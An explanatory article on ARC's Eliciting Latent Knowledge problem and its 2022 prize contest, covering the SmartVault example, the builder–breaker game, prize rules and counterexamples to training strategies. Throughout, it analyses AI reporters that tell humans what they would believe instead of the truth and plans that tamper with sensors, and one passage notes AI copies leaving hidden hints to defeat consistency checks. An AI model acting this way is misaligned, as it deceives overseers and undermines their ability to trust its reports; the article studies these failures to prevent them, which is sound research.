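# Counterexamples as the test for winning ARC's Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize

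## The problem ARC set and the contest it ran

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is how to train a model to answer straightforward questions truthfully when it already has the answer. The knowledge is "latent" because the model uses it in its internal computation but does not reveal it in its ordinary output. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem, proposed a series of training methods that might solve it, and looked for a way to break each one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the report in December 2021. Paul Christiano, who had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, had founded ARC that April. He and Mark Xu were its entire research staff when the report came out,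 and Ajeya Cotra was an outside co-author.

ARC then offered money for better ideas in a contest that opened in the first week of January 2022. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, urged people with no background in alignment research to try it in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). ARC at first planned to stop at the end of January, as readers noted in the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals*. It later judged the entries sent before 14 January as a separate round, which it reported in *ELK first round contest winners*, and took further entries until 15 February. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. An entry won if ARC would need a new counterexample, beyond those it had already published, to defeat it.

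### A diamond, a vault and a camera

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an invented example, the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and moving parts. A skilled enough operator could combine these to stop very sophisticated robbers. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot work out how to run the machinery, so they build an AI to run it.

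The central part of this AI is the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries those actions out. Humans rate forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast video should get the best rating. The humans judge only how the result looks, so they never have to understand the actions, which may be far too complicated for them to follow.

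Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates the weakness with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and then carries the diamond off. If a plan ends this way, the forecast video still shows a diamond on its pedestal, the humans like it, and nothing in the search ranks the plan below one that really stops the thief. ARC uses the word "tampering" for interference that makes sensors show something other than what is happening. Swapping the diamond for a convincing fake has the same effect.

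Some readers mistook the robber story for one about an outsider fooling the AI. Alexander answers that nobody need have fooled it, since the predictor may have forecast the theft accurately. The training selects for plans that earn good ratings, and helping the thief can earn as good a rating as catching him. The search could even find a plan with no thief, in which the vault's own machinery interferes with the camera.

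Christiano and colleagues think that adding cameras and other independent sensors is sensible, but they do not want to depend on them. Relying on extra sensors to keep working against ever more sophisticated plans is an empirical gamble, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors for protection against the vault's own AI is in an unstable position. The group also considered not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted results, but they argue that if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them anyway.

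ARC proposes asking the predictor what happened. If it correctly forecasts the footage after the camera has stopped showing the real room, something in its computation must reflect the tampering, because otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal. If the humans could get that information with a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the plan without learning how the tampering worked. ARC is concerned only with questions like this, about facts that a person would easily grasp if someone pointed them out. The problem excludes hard cases of definition, such as which patterns of atoms count as a strawberry.

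### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor working in two stages, one that infers what is going on and one that extracts a video from the result. To get answers from it, they attach a reporter to the first stage. The reporter takes the predictor's internal state and a question in ordinary language and outputs an answer.

The baseline strategy, which most people would try first, is to train the reporter on easy questions. A weak AI runs the vault, so humans can tell exactly what happened from the video and the list of actions. The AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but clumsily enough that anyone would notice. Humans write down the answers, and the reporter learns to match them. The owner then uses the reporter on plans that no human can follow, hoping it will still answer truthfully. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first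 sight, because the predictor must already understand the scene, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

A reporter that does so is called the direct translator. But a different reporter, the human simulator, would do equally well in training. It works out what a human would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and answers with that. The table shows both reporters' replies to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in three situations.

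| Situation | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Diamond protected | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | Diamond | Yes | No |

Training data can contain only situations like the top two rows, because those are the ones that humans can label reliably. A little notation shows how complete the tie is. Let $x$ be a situation and $q$ a question. Write $h(x,q)$ for what a human would answer after seeing the footage and actions, and $k(x,q)$ for the answer that follows from the predictor's internal state. Training looks for a reporter $R$ with a low loss, the average penalty for disagreeing with the human labels:

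$$L(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(R(x_i,q_i),\, h(x_i,q_i)\big)$$

The human simulator is the reporter $R = h$, so it matches every label by construction. The direct translator is $R = k$. On easy questions $k$ and $h$ agree, so the two reporters have the same loss, and the data don't lead gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss) to favour either. They differ where tampering is undetectable, but humans can't provide correct labels there.

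Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If the humans mislabel three questions in a thousand, the human simulator reproduces all three errors and keeps its perfect score, while the direct translator loses marks for answering those questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues discuss this in an appendix. Their main argument assumes flawless labels, which gives the strategy its best chance, but the strategy still fails their test.

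ARC claims only that gradient descent might land on the human simulator, and that nothing in the strategy rules this out. ARC judges strategies by the worst case, so one coherent scenario of failure is enough to defeat a strategy, however unlikely the scenario. A reader can accept this argument and still expect ordinary training to produce honest answers in practice. ARC chose this strict standard because it feared that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find a replacement.

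### Bayes nets and ontology mismatch

To say exactly how a reporter would go wrong, ARC needed a model of how the predictor works inside. It chose the Bayes net, a network in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. In a tiny net for the vault, one node might represent whether the diamond is on the pedestal and another whether there is tape on the lens, with arrows from both to a third node for the camera image. Given the values of some nodes, the net yields probabilities for the rest. Seeing a diamond on camera raises the probability that the diamond is in the room, but by less if there is any sign of tape.

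In ARC's test case, the predictor works by inference in a very large net of this kind. It fixes the nodes for the first part of the video, $v_1$, and for the actions, $a$. It then computes a joint probability distribution over all the other nodes, $z$, and uses it to forecast the second part of the video, $v_2$. The humans have their own net with different nodes, $u$. They see $v_1$, $a$ and $v_2$, infer the probable values of $u$, and answer from the nodes relevant to the question.

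The two reporters now have precise descriptions. The direct translator holds a function for each human node that computes its value from the predictor's nodes:

$$u_j = f_j(z)$$

Suppose the human node for the diamond's location can take the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country", and the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The function $f_j$ searches these points for the diamond and returns the value that matches its location. A screen that a robber puts in front of the camera does not affect the result.

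The human simulator takes only $v_1$, $a$ and the forecast $v_2$ out of the predictor. It then does the human's inference,

$$P_{\text{human}}(u \mid v_1, a, v_2),$$

and answers from that. Everything else in $z$, including the nodes that reflect the tampering, goes unused. So the two reporters do different work inside. The human simulator has to carry a model of how humans reason and run it, whereas the direct translator needs a kind of dictionary and can lean on inference that the predictor has already done. Many contest entries were attempts to turn this difference into something that training could reward or punish.

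Translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones would be easy if they matched, but ARC worries that they will not. An ontology is the set of concepts someone or something uses to describe the world, and an ontology mismatch is a difference between the predictor's set and ours. Christiano and colleagues give the example of humans who think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while an AI models only atoms. An AI might also forecast events from large-scale patterns in society without representing any individual person's beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, where humans would not recognise the predictor's internal variables as concepts. A question can still have a correct answer despite such a mismatch. An AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields has no node for "chair", but if someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, and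 nobody has swapped it, the AI ought to answer yes.

*ARC's first technical report* identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* sharpened the assumption for the contest by including in the human's net whatever people could come to understand with the help of AI assistants, within a limited computation budget. The predictor's net still reflects some features of reality that this improved human net lacks. A correct translation between the two exists, but nobody knows it, and searching for any mapping that fits the training answers may produce the human simulator.

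Christiano and colleagues expect a trained neural network to be a jumble of heuristics, special-purpose models and procedures nobody has thought of, rather than one tidy Bayes net. They defend the simplification because Bayes nets are a possible way of reasoning about at least some of the world, so a strategy that is supposed to work in every case has to work in this one. They add that a messier model is unlikely to make honesty easier to train. That seems right, though it is a judgment, and they present it as one.

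A commenter under *Prizes for ELK proposals* raised a different objection, that one could in principle print out the AI's net and study it, while nobody knows what the human one looks like. The baseline strategy still fails, because a human simulator can learn how humans reason from their answers. But the asymmetry makes a remedy harder to design, because designers cannot give the training procedure a written list of human concepts and ask it to match them to the AI's.

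### Why there was no answer key

Unlike most technical contests, ARC's had no known solution and no way to check one. For every strategy ARC had thought of, it could describe a situation in which the trained model gives plainly wrong answers despite knowing the right ones. ARC was also unsure whether a solution exists. Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

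Experiments could not fill the gap. The models of 2021 were too weak to forecast the results of tampering that no human could detect, so researchers could not easily create the situation that matters. Even with stronger models, honest answers from one predictor, trained in one way, would not meet the worst-case standard, which covers every way a predictor might turn out.

Proof was also out of reach because proving that a reporter always passes on what the predictor knows requires a definition of "knows", and Christiano and colleagues had only informal criteria. They did not expect a formal definition before someone solved the problem, and until then, they wrote, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They thought this was tolerable for the time being because the failures they had found were so blatant. For example, if a predictor forecasts the exact image that a fake diamond will produce,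 and its reporter says the real diamond is still there, few people will dispute that the model knew the diamond was fake.

ARC could look for failures on paper. It estimated that it could test many strategies this way in the time it would take to build and try one.

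## The rule for winning a prize

### From failure stories to a game

Christiano had described this way of looking for failures on paper earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*. He was worried about egregiously misaligned AI, meaning AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wanted a training algorithm for which nobody could tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. The algorithm also had to be competitive, meaning that it should need only a little more computation than training the same system without any safety method. He alternated between thinking of an algorithm that might succeed and trying to think of a plausible story in which it fails. If he found such a story, he went back to working on the algorithm.

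The rule depends heavily on the word "plausible", and Christiano set a low bar for it. In a reply under the post, he wrote that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible. For example, one of his own stories was about imitative generalization, a proposal in which training searches only for models of the world that humans can understand, whereas ordinary training accepts any model that predicts well. He imagined that the best predictions come from simulating the world atom by atom. Adding a fact like "these atoms are a diamond" would make such a model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave it out.

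Then he noticed a contradiction. The computer that runs the simulation is part of the world, and it can't simulate itself in full detail. This ruled out the story until he found another version, in which the AI reasons roughly about some things and still uses concepts alien to humans. The new version had the same bad ending and no contradiction that he could find, so he returned to improving or replacing the algorithm.

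Christiano thought this work could end well in two ways. He might reach a precise algorithm for which he still had no failure story, and then someone should build and test it. Or the failure stories might combine into a general account of why alignment is impossible in the worst case, which would show what extra assumptions about the world researchers need. He put the chance of finding a strategy without a plausible failure story at 25 to 50%.

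For the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues turned the alternation into a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who describes how they might fail. A round has five steps, shown here with the baseline strategy for the SmartVault:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. In the baseline, humans train the reporter on questions they can answer with confidence.
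2. The breaker proposes a test case, which is a concrete way the world could be in which the strategy might fail. For the baseline, the predictor and the humans use different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that they hope training will produce in this test case, the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, the human simulator.
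5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. They may ask for more detail and point out an inconsistency, or argue that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs another strategy.

Neither player has to spell everything out. The breaker can leave most of the imagined world blank, including who is president, because those details don't affect whether the strategy works. The builder often starts with an idea that covers many possible strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. If that is too hard, the builder fills in details, which makes the breaker's job easier. Christiano and colleagues compare these shortcuts to writing an informal proof that a mathematician expects could be made formal. Either player must be able to be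 more precise if the other asks, and a counterexample that nobody can make precise is a sign that the breaker has relied too much on intuition.

The breaker needs only one failure case because ARC wanted strategies that work however large the models become and whatever they learn. ARC feared that methods could break down suddenly once AI slightly exceeded human ability, especially methods that depend on AI being unable to outsmart people. Fast progress in AI would make the problem worse.

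The group also thought that the worst case might be easier to work on, partly because tests on paper are quick. Christiano had given two more reasons in *My research methodology*. It is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to predict how it will behave in practice, and a researcher who considers a very wide range of failures doesn't need to guess what future AI will look like.

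### What a breaker has to show

A story in which the reporter merely gives a poor answer doesn't count. The breaker has to argue that the answer is bad although the model knows better, and Christiano and colleagues divide this into three claims:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question that someone might ask to clarify the words.
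- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** Usually the question is about something concrete that people easily understand, and the situation is a central example of, say, tampering rather than a borderline one.
- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The clearest sign is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while its reporter denies that the event took place.

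The fake diamond case meets all three conditions. The predictor bases its forecast of the image on the swap, the real diamond is plainly gone, and a model that can predict what people say about "diamond" and "still in the room" should be able to interpret the question. If the plan had chipped the diamond and left most of it on the pedestal, people might disagree about the right answer, and the breaker would need a better example.

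The first of these claims is the least certain. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's contest post, a reader imagined two worlds. In one, people who ask "Is there a diamond in the room?" want to know whether there is one. In the other, they mean only "Do I believe there is one?" Nobody in either world can create a situation where the belief and the truth differ, so both worlds produce the same training data. The reader asked whether a reporter has to answer correctly in both.

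ARC replied that the predictor can tell which world it is in, since it can predict how people would respond to hypothetical questions about diamonds and sensors. If people could still plausibly have asked the wrong question, or the AI could plausibly not have known what they meant, the failure would be ambiguous and would not meet ARC's standard. Another comment objected that such predictions show only that the model knows how humans talk. A model could predict that people will say "No!" when told that the diamond is in a robber's pocket, just by assuming that they believe what they are told. This objection seems fair, and if it is right, ARC's condition lets a breaker win some cases in which the model never had the question in a form it could answer. Christiano and colleagues relied on blatant failures to avoid such problems, and they would have counted a strategy that left only ambiguous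 failures as a very promising step.

Another exchange under the contest post showed that a counterexample can defeat a proposal even when nobody can say what training would produce. A reader suggested training the reporter under a series of human evaluators, starting with one who was easy to fool and making each a little better than the last. The reporter would be severely punished whenever it deceived one of them, and the reader hoped that after enough rounds it would learn never to deceive. The reply was that the reporter might instead learn to answer as the best evaluator in the series would, and so would still miss any tampering that this evaluator would miss.

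In a worst-case game, the breaker may suppose that training finds a reporter that imitates the best evaluator more easily than one that translates honestly. This answers a reader's objection that the reporter could hardly learn to imitate the best evaluator, since it never sees that evaluator's answers while training under the weak ones. The breaker imagines drawing programs at random from a huge set until one passes the training. The builder has to give a compelling argument that gradient descent will not find the bad program.

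Christiano had placed this heavy burden on builders before the contest opened. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, he answered suggestions that other researchers had already made, claiming only that the failures he described were possible, without estimating how probable they were. One suggestion was to show the human what many additional sensors would have recorded, so that tampering would be visible somewhere. He replied with an AI that covertly builds an army of tiny machines, which take the objects in the room apart and replace them with fakes. If someone cracks an egg, the machines imitate the sound and make a yolk. No sensor reveals the trick, and the builder had to show that this could not happen without a human noticing something suspicious in the AI's actions.

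### What an entry had to do

The contest used this game with a lower bar for the builder. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an entry won if it specified a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, meaning one "where the breaker would need to specify something new about the test case" to defeat it. ARC had condensed those counterexamples into nine features that a single situation might have. An entry had to work even in a situation with all nine, or else argue, as the builder can in the fifth step of the game, that some of them are impossible or contradict each other.

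An entry could win a prize even if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found a counterexample to it. ARC told entrants that they didn't need to solve the problem in the worst case, only to offer a proposal that the existing counterexamples didn't defeat, so that a new one was necessary. When it announced the results, ARC published counterexamples to the winning families of proposals as well as to the losing ones.

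A little notation makes the gap visible. Let $W$ be the set of all coherent situations and $C$ the smaller set that a breaker can construct from the counterexamples already published. Write $F(s,w)$ if strategy $s$ could produce a dishonest reporter in situation $w$. The contest required

$$\neg F(s,w) \quad \text{for every } w \in C,$$

whereas a proof that the strategy always works would require

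$$\neg F(s,w) \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

A winning strategy could fail badly somewhere in $W$ outside $C$, and ARC's results post describes where the winners did fail.

A proof would have required a definition of what a model "knows", which ARC lacked, and an exact statement of which situations belong to $W$. In *My research methodology*, Christiano notes that theorists who study algorithms can specify a hard case completely, down to the last vertex and edge of a graph. Nobody can specify a story about the world that completely, because too much is going on in it. He accepted that algorithm theorists therefore have a firmer sense of what counts as a hard case, but he thought the difference was mostly one of degree, since they rarely write out the whole graph either.

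Christiano wrote of his own programme, "I don't expect to literally have a proof-of-safety." At best he expected some convincing arguments and some years in which people had tried and failed to find a plausible failure story. Even then, he thought, experiments could reveal failures nobody had anticipated. A reader asked how this compared with a stricter attitude, in which researchers are satisfied only when they can argue from concrete and very probably true premises that a scheme won't fail. Christiano saw that as a later stopping point in the same process. After researchers have searched for a long time without finding a failure story, they can ask why one seems impossible and try to write down the reason.

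The standards compare as follows.

| Standard | What the strategy has to do | If someone then finds a new failure case |
|---|---|---|
| Contest prize | Work in every case covered by the published counterexamples | The prize stands |
| ARC's own research goal | Survive a hard search for any counterexample | The builder needs another strategy |
| Proof | Work in every case that fits the stated assumptions | The proof contains an error or the case breaks an assumption |

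The contest rule doesn't define what makes a counterexample new, and a breaker can nearly always change some detail. In deciding the awards, ARC asked whether breaking the entry took "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world". An entry could win if breaking it required such an assumption, but not if an assumption that ARC regarded as always available was enough, however new the proposal was. This test makes the rule more specific, but people can disagree about which assumptions are substantive, and ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls.

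A strategy also had to be competitive to count as a solution. One reader had sent ARC a sketch in which training rewards the predictor for using concepts that humans can recognise. ARC thought its existing counterexamples broadly covered the idea. A commenter explained that the best model for making predictions might be one that humans cannot follow, so a developer who insisted on familiar concepts could lose to one who didn't. The reader then asked why this objection wouldn't defeat every proposal, since they all push training away from something easy.

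The answer depended on which part of the system a method made more expensive. The game assumes a predictor trained just as a developer with no interest in safety would train it, and adds the reporter afterwards. If the reporter costs 10% as much to train as the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost makes the whole system only about a tenth more expensive. Changing how the predictor thinks could cost far more. In effect, entrants could redesign the reporter quite freely but had to leave the predictor's training alone.

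ARC warned entrants that the breaker would keep making one move, which it called "get what you train for". If an entry trains a model to reduce some loss, the breaker will suppose that the model chooses its answers to make that loss small. The entrant then has to explain why the model wouldn't learn to do this, or why the method works even if it does. ARC also doubted that better training data alone could solve the problem. It was most interested in entries whose loss depended on the model's internal structure, and it held entries that only penalised behaviour to a higher standard.

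But ARC excused entrants from one group of counterexamples. A reader pointed out that some strategies check several copies of a model for consistency on the assumption that the copies can't communicate. A sufficiently capable AI might notice the test and leave hints for its other copies in the environment. ARC agreed that in the worst case this kind of failure affects every proposal in its own report, but it preferred to work on other difficulties first, and conceded that this was partly an aesthetic judgment. It said it would definitely pay $50,000 for an entry if this was the only kind of counterexample it could find.

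### What ARC offered to pay for

The announced awards ran from $5,000 to $50,000.

| Award | Ground |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | ARC thinks the entry clears the bar |
| In between | The idea is promising but ARC had already considered it, or the entry brings a new counterexample, clarifies part of the problem or is interesting in some other way |
| $50,000 | ARC had not considered the idea, and it seems promising enough or takes a new idea to break |

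ARC didn't explain how "a new idea to break" differs from the new counterexample that any winning strategy requires, so entrants could not tell before submitting what separated the bottom of the prize scale from the top. They could submit several proposals but could expect little more than the prize for their best one.

ARC paid for strategies it knew how to break, and for ideas it had already had, partly because the prize had aims beyond buying a solution. ARC said that a major purpose was to support people while they came to understand the problem well enough to contribute. Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find researchers whom ARC might hire. A person who invents a strategy that gets past every known objection has shown the skill that a builder needs, even if the strategy fails a week later.

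The list of known objections could grow while the contest ran. If several people sent similar ideas, ARC reserved the right to describe the idea in a comment under the contest post, credit the people who had sent it, and add a counterexample. Later entries also had to handle that counterexample, so a strategy that would have won a prize one week might not win one the next. ARC had already added counterexamples for everybody else when it gave retroactive prizes to four people for ideas that predated the contest: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. Because ARC asked entrants to keep their proposals private until 15 February, late entrants knew only the failures that ARC had chosen to publish.

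ARC accepted a very broad or vague idea if it came with a new counterexample showing why the whole category could not work. Without a counterexample, an entrant had to describe the proposal precisely enough for ARC to see how to implement it, because a breaker can't fairly defeat a strategy that its builder may redefine after every attack. An entrant could also send a broad idea with one exact instance of it. ARC advised anyone proposing a regularizer, a penalty added in training to favour one kind of reporter over another, to have in mind at least one concrete case with all nine features and to be able to confirm that the penalty favours the direct translator there.

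Entrants could email ARC a rough outline, and ARC would try to tell them whether it qualified, might qualify after they clarified it or dealt with a particular problem, was unlikely to be on track, or definitely did not qualify. Sometimes ARC would reply that it could not easily understand the proposal. ARC also promised to try to answer every clarifying question in the comments, "no matter how 'dumb'", but warned that it might run out of time if too many people wrote.

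An outsider still could not apply the rule mechanically. ARC stated that it would award prizes at its discretion and that the "rules of the game" were not fully precise. The same few people wrote the list, played the breaker, decided whether a counterexample was new and set the amount. They never paid the top award they had announced, and no prize exceeded $20,000.

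## How ARC broke its own proposals before the contest

Most of the counterexamples that entrants had to overcome came from the December 2021 report, in which Christiano and colleagues played both builder and breaker. After the baseline strategy failed, they tried three ways of collecting better training data and five penalties meant to favour the direct translator. They found a counterexample to each, although they had doubts about two of the counterexamples. Christiano then found counterexamples to other researchers' proposals.

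### Better training data

The baseline failed because its labels recorded only what a person could tell from the video and the actions. An obvious remedy is to get labels from somebody who knows more. A trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool other humans who are watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates observers would wrongly say the same, while the direct translator would answer correctly.

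The breaker responds with a reporter that still reasons within the human's Bayes net, but more thoroughly than any single observer, so it checks all hundred weaknesses. It misses the operator's tampering only where the predictor also misses it, and in those cases the direct translator is wrong too. The training data therefore can't distinguish the two reporters. Their answers differ only when the AI finds an attack that depends on something missing from the human net, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory.

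The second data strategy therefore enlarges the human net. AI assistants help people run experiments and weigh arguments, and Christiano and colleagues generously assume that these assistants are honest and safe. In their counterexample, people who have to understand every step may need far more computation to reach the knowledge that gradient descent built into the predictor. For example, a stronger successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The humans would then either know less than the predictor and mislabel some tampering, or use so much computation that the method is no longer competitive.

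Imitative generalization tries to close this gap by searching directly for the change to the human net that lets people make the best predictions. Ideally, someone who adopts the change learns how transistors behave and still knows what a diamond is. But as in Christiano's earlier failure story, the best net may have no node for diamonds, so a person using it can predict the video but can't say whether the diamond is gone. The group compares this to receiving the source code of a simulated universe from the aliens who run it. People might eventually see which parts of the code correspond to familiar objects, but the group had no procedure for recognising a correct match in an arbitrary net, so the original problem remained.

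### Penalties on size and computing time

The remaining strategies add a penalty $\Omega(R)$ to the reporter's training loss $L(R)$. Training then minimises

$$L(R) + \lambda\,\Omega(R),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The two reporters tie on $L$, so the one with the smaller $\Omega$ wins.

Christiano and colleagues began by penalising complexity, for example with weight decay, which discourages large parameters. The direct translator's dictionary should be shorter than the human simulator's model of how people think, and the builder can widen the gap by training a reporter for a single question. The direct translator then needs only one dictionary entry, while the human simulator still needs nearly all of its model.

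This fails when the dictionary is long. The human model has a fixed size, but the translation can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. If the question is how many people are in a room, translation is fairly easy for a predictor that models the room as rigid bodies, harder for one that uses molecules, and harder still for one that uses atoms or fields. The group admits that the translation in this example can't grow forever, since the physical world has finite complexity, but other kinds of mismatch might have the same effect.

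ARC also tested the argument in detail on a case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor knows the grid and its rules. People in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and explain what they see in terms of objects, such as a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of every object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores rules for how objects behave, and ARC argues that these grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the translator is longer than the simulator. It may also take longer to run, because it has to match every cell.

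A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to run its inference to answer even a simple question, while the direct translator can look the answer up. But looking things up also takes time in a big enough net. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator needs 2 million operations per question, whatever the size of the predictor. The direct translator has to inspect one in every thousand of the predictor's $N$ nodes, at one operation each, so it needs $N/1000$ operations.

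| Nodes in the predictor's net | Direct translator's operations | Human simulator's operations | Reporter with the smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | 2 million | Direct translator |
| 2 billion | 2 million | 2 million | Tie |
| 10 trillion | 10 billion | 2 million | Human simulator |

Beyond 2 billion nodes, training with this penalty favours the wrong reporter. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help, because it scales both reporters' penalties equally. If harder training questions made the human simulator ten times slower, the two reporters would tie at 20 billion nodes instead, and training would still favour the wrong one for any larger predictor. The builder needs the human simulator's computation time to grow as fast as the predictor.

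It might, because the example leaves out that the human simulator may need more computation as the training questions require harder inference, since it does the best inference it can. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's inference, and the computation this saves may grow with the predictor. The breaker replies that the training questions may not be hard in the right way. Working out the plain text behind an encrypted message, for example, is extremely hard, but it would defeat both reporters. The builder needs questions that the predictor has already answered in making its predictions and that a simulated human could answer only with a great deal of computation. Christiano and colleagues had no recipe for producing such questions, but could not rule one out, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones.

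### Penalties on late variables and on fitting many predictors

The human simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can read variables from earlier in the computation. This suggests penalizing the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the predictor's variables that it reads. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest variables and work out the rest itself without penalty.

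A large predictor helped the human simulator under the time penalty but now counts against it, because running the predictor to the end takes a lot of computation. For example, a robber might put a screen in front of the camera and take the diamond. Long afterwards the screen rips, and the video shows that something is wrong. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator needs the predictor to keep running until it has worked out whether the screen will rip.

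The breaker's reporter also answers early. It stops when it finds an argument that the diamond will be in the room or that the human will believe it is. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will then steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. When he tampers, it is still uncertain whether he will steal the diamond, but it is already certain that the human will believe it is there, so the reporter says the diamond is safe. If looking for either kind of argument ever saves time on the training questions, the penalty rewards a reporter for doing it.

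Christiano and colleagues proposed another penalty, which grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. The direct translator might find the diamond by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 of the predictor's net are equal, so its answers turn to gibberish if someone rewires the net. The human simulator reads only the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way and receives a larger penalty.

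This answers the objection that defeated the complexity penalty. A long dictionary contains a lot of information about the net it translates, so its parameters can also help describe the predictor. The predictor and the direct translator together might then need fewer parameters than the predictor and the human simulator together, even if the direct translator is longer than the human simulator.

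But a bad reporter can memorise a description of the expected predictor. Before answering each question, it makes a random spot check of the predictor against that description. If they don't match, it answers nonsense, and otherwise it answers as a human would. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, which is the best possible score. The spot check adds very little computation, so the only significant addition is the memorised description. That description is short if the predictor applies the same few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms, even though running such a predictor takes a lot of computation.

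One objection to this counterexample is that a good predictor also has to know how the world starts out, including the people in it and their psychology, which can't be described briefly. The group replied that the human simulator captures how people answer questions just as well as the direct translator does, so this part of the predictor gives neither an advantage. They doubted that the objection would save the penalty, but did not consider the question completely settled.

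### Checking answers against each other

The bad reporters so far treat each situation separately and give whatever answer will convince a human. A penalty on inconsistency compares their answers across many situations. In a numerical example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing looks wrong. An innocent-looking action $X$, such as repeatedly reading one place in memory, helps corrupt the camera. When $X$ occurs, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%. Humans can notice $X$ but don't understand its importance, so they put the chance at 1%.

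Given $X$, the predictor therefore expects the diamond to look safe about 50% of the time, while humans would expect 2%. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%. If the two events are independent, they occur together about 0.5% of the time. The human simulator starts from the predicted video and looks for an explanation that a human would find likely. When the diamond looks safe, it treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely, so it reports each in about 25% of cases. Independent events with those frequencies would occur together about 6% of the time, but the human simulator almost never reports both, because one is enough to explain the video. Training can penalise this suspicious pattern.

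The check could also make dishonesty harder to sustain. Two suspects questioned in separate rooms have much more trouble keeping a false story straight, because neither knows what the other has been asked. Complexity theorists have a precise result of this kind about provers who can't communicate. The group hoped that honesty would be the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent when it couldn't predict the comparisons.

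The breaker's reporter begins with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that a checker might test, and adjusts the answers to remove them. It can overcorrect until it looks more consistent than the direct translator. To do this, it must know in which direction humans are wrong about $X$. The simplest way to find out is to run the enormous predictor several times, but a medium-sized model would take less computation. If the predictor's net is a trillion times the size of the human one, a model twice the size of the human net might reveal the human errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. The group called their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and this is the least secure of their eight counterexamples. It assumes that a suitable medium-sized model exists and that the adjusted answers pass every check.

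In all these rounds, the breaker used the Alignment Research Center's "get what you train for" move, asking which reporter would score best on the builder's new objective. If the labels come from operators, the winner reasons like a very thorough operator. If the objective rewards quick answers, the winner stops once the human's belief is settled. If it rewards fitting only one predictor, the winner memorises that predictor, and if it rewards consistency, the winner makes its answers agree. An extra term in the loss changes what a bad reporter must do to score well, but it favours the direct translator only if cheating becomes harder than answering honestly. ARC thought that if any behaviour-based method unexpectedly worked, it would probably be one that reliably made cheating hard to compute, perhaps with the AI's own help in calculating the loss.

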